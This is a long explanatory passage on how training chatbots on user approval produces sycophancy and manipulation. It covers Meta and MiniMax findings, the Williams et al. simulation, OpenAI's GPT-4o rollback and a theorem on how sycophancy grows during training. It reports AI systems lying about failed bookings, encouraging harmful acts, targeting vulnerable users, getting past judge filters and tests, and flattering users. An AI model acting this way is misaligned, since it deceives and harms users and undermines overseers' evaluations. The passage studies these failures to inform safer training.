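Chai still describes its work in terms of engagement and retention. Its *Applied Research* page lists RLHF, rejection sampling (another name for best-of-N) and DPO among its methods, and links better AI to engagement and revenue. On its blog, Chai calls retention its "north star metric" and conversation length a stand-in that is easier to measure. In a 2025 promotional text on the website of WFMJ, an American television station, the company said training on human preferences had made conversations more engaging and improved 30-day retention. These pages don't specify which reactions the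 company rewards today.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them between 2024 and April 2025, testing each for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much they used them.

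The main reward came from paid annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta also trained models to predict whether a real user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but decided against using these as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was often thanking them or wishing them good night, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to give flattery high scores. It also scored clarifying questions too low, because people save their thumbs-up for the final answer. Meta used the two predictors only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

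Optimising too hard for annotators' preferences also backfired for Meta. For version 12, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Among people who used the characters, use fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

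Version 12 also used too many emojis. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, much as Larson removed laughter. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Removing laughter from the text before scoring may therefore not be enough for a meme generator that learns from chats full of "haha".

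The Chinese company MiniMax, which runs the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, also found problems with training on raw reactions. According to its paper *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, models trained directly on likes, session time or message counts drifted towards "clickbait" or became bland and repetitive. The company now has annotators use its apps as customers would, and it filters their reactions before training on them. It found that session time predicted satisfaction well and message count less well, which fits Chai's results. It also noticed that users ask for new versions of a reply mostly at emotional high points, such as a confession of love, because they want the moment to be perfect. Under Chai's second signal, those replies would have counted as failures.

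Both companies, then, use annotators as an intermediate step between their users and the reward. Neither reports how its training affected the users most likely to come to harm. Meta's list of response characteristics also omits sycophancy, although the proportion of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if a developer rewarded a chatbot directly for user approval. The study used simulated users because encouraging real people to gamble or steal would be unethical.

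The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, so 160 conversations would supply ten of each. The researchers trained the model on these labels with KTO, which doesn't need paired examples, then used the new version to collect more ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

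There were four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | Keeping quiet about a failed booking | To hide the failure or put the user off booking |
| Advice on actions | The user trying something risky and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
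| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the therapy setting, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on not getting caught. The starting model had almost never behaved like this, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

The booking setting shows deception most clearly. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user could not see. Users gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them it had made the booking. Sometimes it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether New York was a good idea in that weather.

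Users in the third setting were undecided, for instance about whether to try smoking or online bingo. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model could therefore get higher ratings by changing what users did as well as by telling them what they wanted to hear. Training several sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, also increased harmful behaviour, so the results were not limited to one small model.

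### Singling out 2% of users

Most people who ask a therapist for help with gambling don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into a group that rewarded harmful encouragement and a group that rewarded good advice. The model received a short background note on each user, like the memory many chatbots keep. Notes for the first group suggested the person was gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while notes for the second described someone independent.

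Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one demonstration, the researchers gave it two nearly identical messages with different character traits in the notes, and it encouraged one user's harmful habit and helped the other user.

The exact formula for the ideal solution, given earlier, shows why a small group of vulnerable users isn't safe. It sets the probability of each reply using the rewards for replies to that particular prompt, which includes the user's note, so other users' ratings don't affect the result. If the group is smaller, the model has fewer examples to learn from, but the same reply to that group still gets the highest reward.

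Because these notes made it almost obvious who was vulnerable, Williams and colleagues also tried other cues. In one version, the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit this even faster, perhaps because notes describing users as gullible had made it more careful. In another version, there were no notes and both groups opened with the same message, so the model had to judge from the user's next message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. But half of the users in these follow-up tests were vulnerable, so the tests don't show that the model could find a 2% minority from such weak evidence.

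### Why averages and standard tests can miss it

Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and rate harmful replies 9 and good advice 4, while other users rate harmful replies 2 and good advice 8. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 7.92. A model that gives harmful replies to the vulnerable users and good advice to everyone else averages 8.02. A developer watching average satisfaction would see a slight improvement.

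Reading conversations at random might not help much either. A sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. If the sample does include someone from that group, the reviewer will probably see one or two bad replies among dozens of good ones, and these can look like ordinary mistakes.

Standard tests have a different weakness. They can miss harmful behaviour, such as telling a gullible gambler to keep playing, because they don't contain the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues gave their models two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more highly when the user claims to have written it. Even the models trained entirely on exploitable users often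 scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests.

The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. A developer who checked this reasoning for bad intentions would rarely have found any. It is unclear whether this written reasoning reflects how the model arrives at its replies.

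### Safety data and judge filters

The first remedy Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human judgements about which replies are more helpful or less harmful. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which mainly made the problem harder to find and could easily have led a developer to conclude that the remedy had worked.

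This probably happened because the two kinds of training rarely conflicted. The model learned from the safety data how to answer general questions, and from the thumbs ratings how to answer a particular kind of user in a particular kind of conversation.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried giving it a plain instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, on which they removed any conversation that scored above 2. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best and none was reliable.

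In the therapy and political settings, the judge detected most of the harmful replies. The model still became more harmful by learning from borderline conversations that the judge let through. Each round kept the highest-rated of the conversations that passed, so training probably favoured replies that the judge only just accepted.

In the booking setting, the filter backfired. It stopped the model from falsely claiming to have made a booking, a lie users would soon have discovered, but the model learned to talk them out of booking instead. The judge often failed to flag this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A filter on a meme generator's training data could similarly remove slurs but leave memes that make the same point by insinuation.

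### How realistic the feedback is

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. Booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up smoking don't reliably give their chatbot better ratings afterwards. But their aim was to show that manipulation can emerge, and they argue that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for that. Some people want validation, judge advice before its effects appear, or can't see what the chatbot has done. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

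The reply is convincing about what could happen, but a real service would also need enough feedback from that minority. The experiment labelled one conversation in eight, whereas Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of replies at Meta received a heart. If 2% of users are vulnerable and react as often as everyone else, one reply in 50,000 would receive a heart from a vulnerable user. A service that sends ten million replies a day would collect about 200 of these, which might be enough to learn from, but a small app would collect hardly any.

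The model also needs some sign of which users are vulnerable, and people seem to provide many. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks such as work assignments and gradually begun to confide in the chatbot, often because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden friends. Some described becoming dependent on it, and some kept using it although they knew it mostly took their side. The study examined how people use chatbots, so it can't show how training affected the chatbots' behavior, but a model with access to these conversations could identify lonely users without an explicit note.

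*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can stand in for real users. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each person using that person's profile. The simulated users' overall ranking closely matched the real one, and they favoured sycophantic replies about as much as people did. GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual preferences. After reading a person's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held the conversations itself, it was right 32% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be fairly reliable for testing whether approval rewards flattery in general, but unreliable for predicting which people a model would learn to exploit.

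### What real users reward

Kirk and colleagues' experiment also tested the effect of training on real preferences. Two of the four chatbots were versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained with DPO, using ratings collected two years earlier from a larger group that included the same 530 people. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each individual. Participants, who didn't know which chatbot was which, rated these versions 4 to 6 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale.

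Another language model scored the trained versions as more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more friend-like in their behavior, by 0.63 points. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either quality, even after the researchers controlled for reply length, but they valued specific, concrete answers more. These associations suggest that specificity would account for about 2.2 points of improvement and sycophancy for about 1.1. Training on real preferences thus moved the model in the direction that Williams and colleagues feared, but much less far, and mostly for better reasons. Adapting to individuals added only about 1.5 points, so there was little sign that the model had learned to please each person in a different way. The researchers did not test whether it treated vulnerable participants differently.

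Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from everyday use are more worrying. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs or replace their own judgement. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or write every message the user sends to a romantic partner. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

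In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with moderate or severe risk had a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Users who don't realise that a reply has misled them can't rate it down for doing so.

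These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They are still the closest evidence that real users include a minority like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, they generated 32 replies and used the reward model to select one. Selecting from more replies didn't make the selected ones much more or less risky. Criteria beyond user approval may have offset the preference for risky replies found in the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they didn't train the reward model to avoid those replies.

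## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot on simulated thumbs ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Among several changes, it added a training reward based on real users' ratings. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI published two explanations of the episode, at a time when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short notice from 29 April, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a longer account from 2 May. Neither gives the reward weights or the test results, but later reporting provides some of the missing details.

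### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

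By then users had filled social media with examples. One user had proposed selling a novelty product called "shit on a stick". The model's reply, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), called the idea "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and praised its "memeability". Another user said they had told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and received the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, adds that OpenAI declined to comment on that case. When a third user complained about the flattery, the model replied that noticing it showed "a higher level of self-awareness than most", according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

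People post the most striking replies they get, so these examples don't show how often the model behaved this way. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

On 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI's old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". In a later correction to his published comparison of the two prompts, Willison wrote that OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" instruction didn't cause the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback.

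### How several rewards became one

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by first training it to imitate good replies and then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for its models) and whether users like it. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the model behaves.

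The company hasn't published its formula. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum, like the one X uses to rank posts:

reward = w₁ × main score + w₂ × predicted thumbs-up + …

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering reply. In this invented example, the candid reply has a main score of 0.8 and a predicted chance of a thumbs-up of 0.4, while the flattering reply has a main score of 0.5 and a predicted chance of 0.9. The developers then consider two changes. The first gives the thumbs-up prediction 30% of the weight and the main score 70%. The second lets the model use its memory of earlier conversations, which makes its praise sound better informed and raises the flattering reply's main score to 0.6.

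| Changes made | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs-up reward | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Memory | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but with both, training would favour flattery. The main score is still higher for the candid reply in every row, but with both changes it has too little influence to decide the result. Testing the changes separately would not have revealed this, and OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments independently before combining them into one model.

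### What OpenAI established about the cause

The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that in combination they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

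OpenAI did not conclude that thumbs ratings alone caused the problem. It also didn't report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, which would have been the most direct way to find out, and it didn't say what the primary signal was. It is also unclear whether the thumbs data was new. The May post describes an additional reward based on it, but the April notice lists thumbs ratings among the signals the company already used to teach its models.

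A later New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a simpler explanation. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, it reports that the company's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That fits OpenAI's version if user approval was the largest of several causes. But the article also reports that the previous version of the model, from late March, was already sycophantic, so the reward added in April can't explain all of the sycophancy.

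### Why the review missed it

OpenAI tested the update in four ways. It ran automated tests of general usefulness, personality, and skills such as maths and coding. It ran safety tests, which focused on harm caused by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's.

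The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But according to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave the users' response more weight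 than the testers' doubts and released the model. Willison considered this the biggest mistake of the episode.

An A/B test was also a poor way to find harm to a small minority of users, because average ratings tend to hide it. After a later model had replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people.

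### Approval as both reward and test

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Thumbs ratings were also a reward in training. A good test result therefore showed that the training had pleased users, but not that pleasing them had improved the model. If users rate flattery too highly, their ratings inflate both the reward and the test result.

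The test provided some protection, because live users can expose a reward model that predicts their taste badly. But it could not reveal a gap between what users like and what is good for them, because that gap comes from their own ratings.

Approval seems to have influenced the model a third time, between training and the release decision. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI made many candidate versions, used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful, and tried those on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and came back more often each day. Picking the most popular of several versions is a form of best-of-N selection, which pushes the result further towards approval even without retraining.

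The daily return rate also complicates OpenAI's first explanation. In April the company wrote that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but HH did better on return visits as well as on immediate preference. A longer test might have shown people tiring of the praise, although people who depend on a chatbot also come back every day. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

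A more recent experiment shows that approval can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with four system prompts. The "objective" prompt told the model to put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic prompts told it to agree and validate to different degrees, and a baseline prompt had no such instructions. In the first test, each version answered factual questions and a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the more sycophantic version 8.7%.

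Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. They rated the objective version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the baseline and the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. A company that chose a version by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one and had no reason to prefer the baseline to one that gave in almost every time.

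Each version had only about 50 users per task, so the study could have missed small differences. Participants may also have disliked the objective version's manner, since it was instructed to point out problems in their reasoning. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality between versions, so the lower ratings don't seem to reflect worse help.

None of this explains why the public turned on a model that test users had liked. People may enjoy praise in a single reply but grow suspicious when every reply contains it. A reporter for Fortune (2025) enjoyed hearing that an outline was "amazing" and "a game-changer", then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. Someone who gives the first few compliments a thumbs-up may never go back to change the ratings. Alternatively, the complaints may have come from a vocal minority while most people were still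 satisfied.

For a meme generator, the equivalent mistake would be to rely on shares to train the model, choose between versions and decide whether to release the winner. A poor result on a check that doesn't depend on sharing, such as a survey of viewers, would need to be enough to stop a release, even if the share rate was excellent.

### What changed after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. These promises address the main failure because they allow testers' judgement to block a model that did well in A/B tests. How well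 they work depends on whether managers will delay a release when doing so means losing users.

The rollback removed only the most extreme version. According to the Times, OpenAI restored the March version, known internally as GG, because it didn't want to lose that update's gains in maths, science and coding. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024 instead, and OpenAI's posts don't identify which version it restored.) Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which would include GG.

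GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized, and three died. The cases show why it matters if a chatbot agrees too readily with someone in distress. They aren't evidence of what the thumbs reward did, because HH was available for only a few days and at least one of the most serious cases, a teenager who talked to ChatGPT about suicide, began in March.

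### GPT-5 and the people who missed GPT-4o

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI made sycophancy part of the training reward. It generated replies to conversations representative of real use, scored each for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports these results on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
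|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early tests on real traffic, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. Training is a more lasting remedy than the emergency change to the system prompt, which OpenAI acknowledges has less effect. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same method to score replies in training and in these tests. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that method detects. User preferences also still influenced the system, because OpenAI continuously trained the component that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a message, partly on how often people preferred the replies.

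Many users disliked the change. They complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport with ChatGPT and couldn't follow the private language they had built with GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them needed more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It used their feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

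People can want a warm chatbot without wanting a dishonest one, but some do value being agreed with. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings towards sycophancy or related behaviour. A developer can't easily tell from a thumbs-up whether a user is rewarding warmth or agreement.

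Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, the Times reported. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A more flattering model might have helped staff meet that goal, though the memo doesn't show that OpenAI weakened its controls on sycophancy.

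OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder pointed out that ChatGPT has so many users that this could have been hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions in protest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own versions. By then Altman had described GPT-4o as a model "some users really love" that was also causing some users harm they didn't want.

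### How laboratories test for it now

OpenAI's later tests also cover the possible effects of flattery. For an update in October 2025, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations (OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025)). It also added test conversations on emotional reliance.

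OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a wider range of tests, many built from difficult conversations with real users. The company tests how the model treats people under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. The company also wants the model to avoid encouraging dependency in users of any age. It now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them internally, though it introduced that rule because of the models' hacking ability, not the GPT-4o episode.

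Anthropic has measured sycophancy in conversations where people ask Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company describes an automatic classifier that checks whether Claude is willing to push back, keeps its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit and speaks frankly. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall figure alone would not have shown which subjects were worst affected. The classifier can make mistakes, but unlike OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025, it doesn't treat a user's approval as evidence of a good reply.

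The problem has persisted despite such testing. In November 2026, Gubailovsky reported in the Russian magazine TechInsider on a Stanford study that retested 50 widely cited quirks of language models, using the original prompts, on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished from the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 could still be right, since they compare one company's models on its own test conversations, but they aren't evidence that the industry has solved the problem.

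## How a small preference for agreement can grow in training

In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI did not explain how a mild preference for agreeable replies could lead to such extravagant flattery. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that when agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards than corrections, training makes agreement more common, and a small difference in reward can cause a large change in behaviour. Researchers at Meta have since measured people's preference for agreeable answers and found it weaker than is assumed in many explanations of sycophancy.

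### The condition for growth

Shapira and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false claim that the user has stated or implied. They start from the exact formula for ideal training given earlier:

trained probability = starting probability × exp(η × r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, η is the optimisation strength, and Z, which rescales the probabilities, is the average of exp(η × r) over the starting model's answers. Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The main theorem follows in a few lines of algebra:

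change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(η × r)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is positive if exp(η × r) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for corrections, and negative if it is lower. Since Z is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether training raises or lowers sycophancy. Put simply, agreement grows when agreeing answers make up a larger share of the high-reward answers than of all answers, even if they are a minority of both.

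Because A is always 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form:

Cov = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)

The starting model agrees with probability p, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(η × r) for agreeing answers and corrections, respectively. The product p × (1 − p) is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1. A slightly biased reward therefore has little effect if the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim.

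### A worked example

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20, so we can assign corrections a reward of 0 and agreeing answers a reward of 0.20.

When η is 5, exp(η × r) is 1 for a correction and (55/45)⁵ = 2.73 for an agreeing answer. Z is 0.3 × 2.73 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52. The trained model therefore agrees 54% of the time (0.3 × 2.73 / 1.52). The table also shows results for other values of η, a stronger preference, and a model that rarely agreed before training.

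| η | Starts at 30%, raters split 55–45 | Starts at 30%, raters split 60–40 | Starts at 1%, raters split 55–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 39% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 76% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 96% | 7.0% |

Within each column, the raters' preference is the same in every row. In the first column, they would choose the correction in 45% of comparisons, but with η at 10 the model corrects the user only 24% of the time.

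The value of η means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling η. A developer therefore can't look up a safe setting in this table.

Best-of-N selection can amplify a small preference even more, because it depends only on the order of the rewards, not the size of the gap. In this example, keeping the best of four answers produces agreement whenever at least one of the four agrees, which happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Chai's app usually drew four candidates, which would increase agreement here as much as raising η to 10. Real rewards also vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, so a correction sometimes outscores an agreeing answer, which weakens the effect.

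The theorem holds for any trait that one can label as present or absent. If 5% of a generator's memes mock some group, and people prefer those memes 60 to 40, training with η = 5 would raise their share to 29%.

### What the theorem assumes

The percentages in the table also hold when rewards vary, provided that the rewards for agreeing answers and corrections vary around their averages in the same way. Otherwise, whether agreement rises or falls can depend on η. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually clear and kind, have a reward of 3. If agreement starts at 30%, it rises to 37% with η at 1 but falls to 13% with η at 2, because stronger training gives more weight to the few excellent corrections. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could have the opposite effect.

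The analysis also assumes unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models make errors, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap remains if the raters' preference is large enough relative to those errors. For a 55–45 preference, if all the probabilities involved lie between 10% and 90%, this guarantee holds only if the reward model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average. A less accurate reward model might or might not learn the gap.

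Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's false belief. If the second explanation is right, sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but the researchers did not test this conjecture. With thumbs-up buttons, the user does both, and the same would be true of someone who asks for a meme about their own opinion and then shares it.

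### A penalty for agreement

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

λ = (1/η) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if that is negative

In the worked example, λ is 0.20 for every value of η. Both kinds of answer then have the same reward, and agreement stays at 30%. Many other changes would also stop agreement from rising. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It therefore interferes as little as possible with what else the model learns from the reward.

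The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what was there at the start. It also requires the developer to know which claims are false and to detect agreement reliably, including agreement expressed through hints or selective framing. A detector that mistakes true claims for false ones would train the model to correct people who are right. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt is impractical, so the researchers also derive a single λ for all prompts with false claims. This holds only the average steady, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

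The researchers did not train a model with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that subtracted a similar signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The developer of a meme generator could use the same formula and let A mark memes that mock a group. This would keep such memes at their starting frequency without discarding the rest of the share data.

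### How often real reward models favour agreement

To test whether the condition holds in practice, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user either added a doubtful guess to a factual question or challenged the model's first answer to one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human preferences then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

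On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the reward favoured corrections, so training should make a model less sycophantic there. The researchers checked this with best-of-N selection. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on prompts where the reward favoured corrections. The same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers, so this match with the theory is less surprising than it looks. The result does show that a reward gap measured on answers written on request also applies to a model's ordinary answers. In a separate comparison, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the same model before reinforcement learning.

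The 30% to 40% figure may be too high. Answers written under instructions to agree may also sound warmer and more confident, and the reward models may have been scoring that tone rather than the agreement. The paper's prompt types also include one in which the user guesses correctly. If those prompts count towards the figure, some of the agreement was correct.

### Whether people prefer flattery

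The theorem applies only if raters favour agreement, and some of the clearest evidence that they do comes from experiments on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

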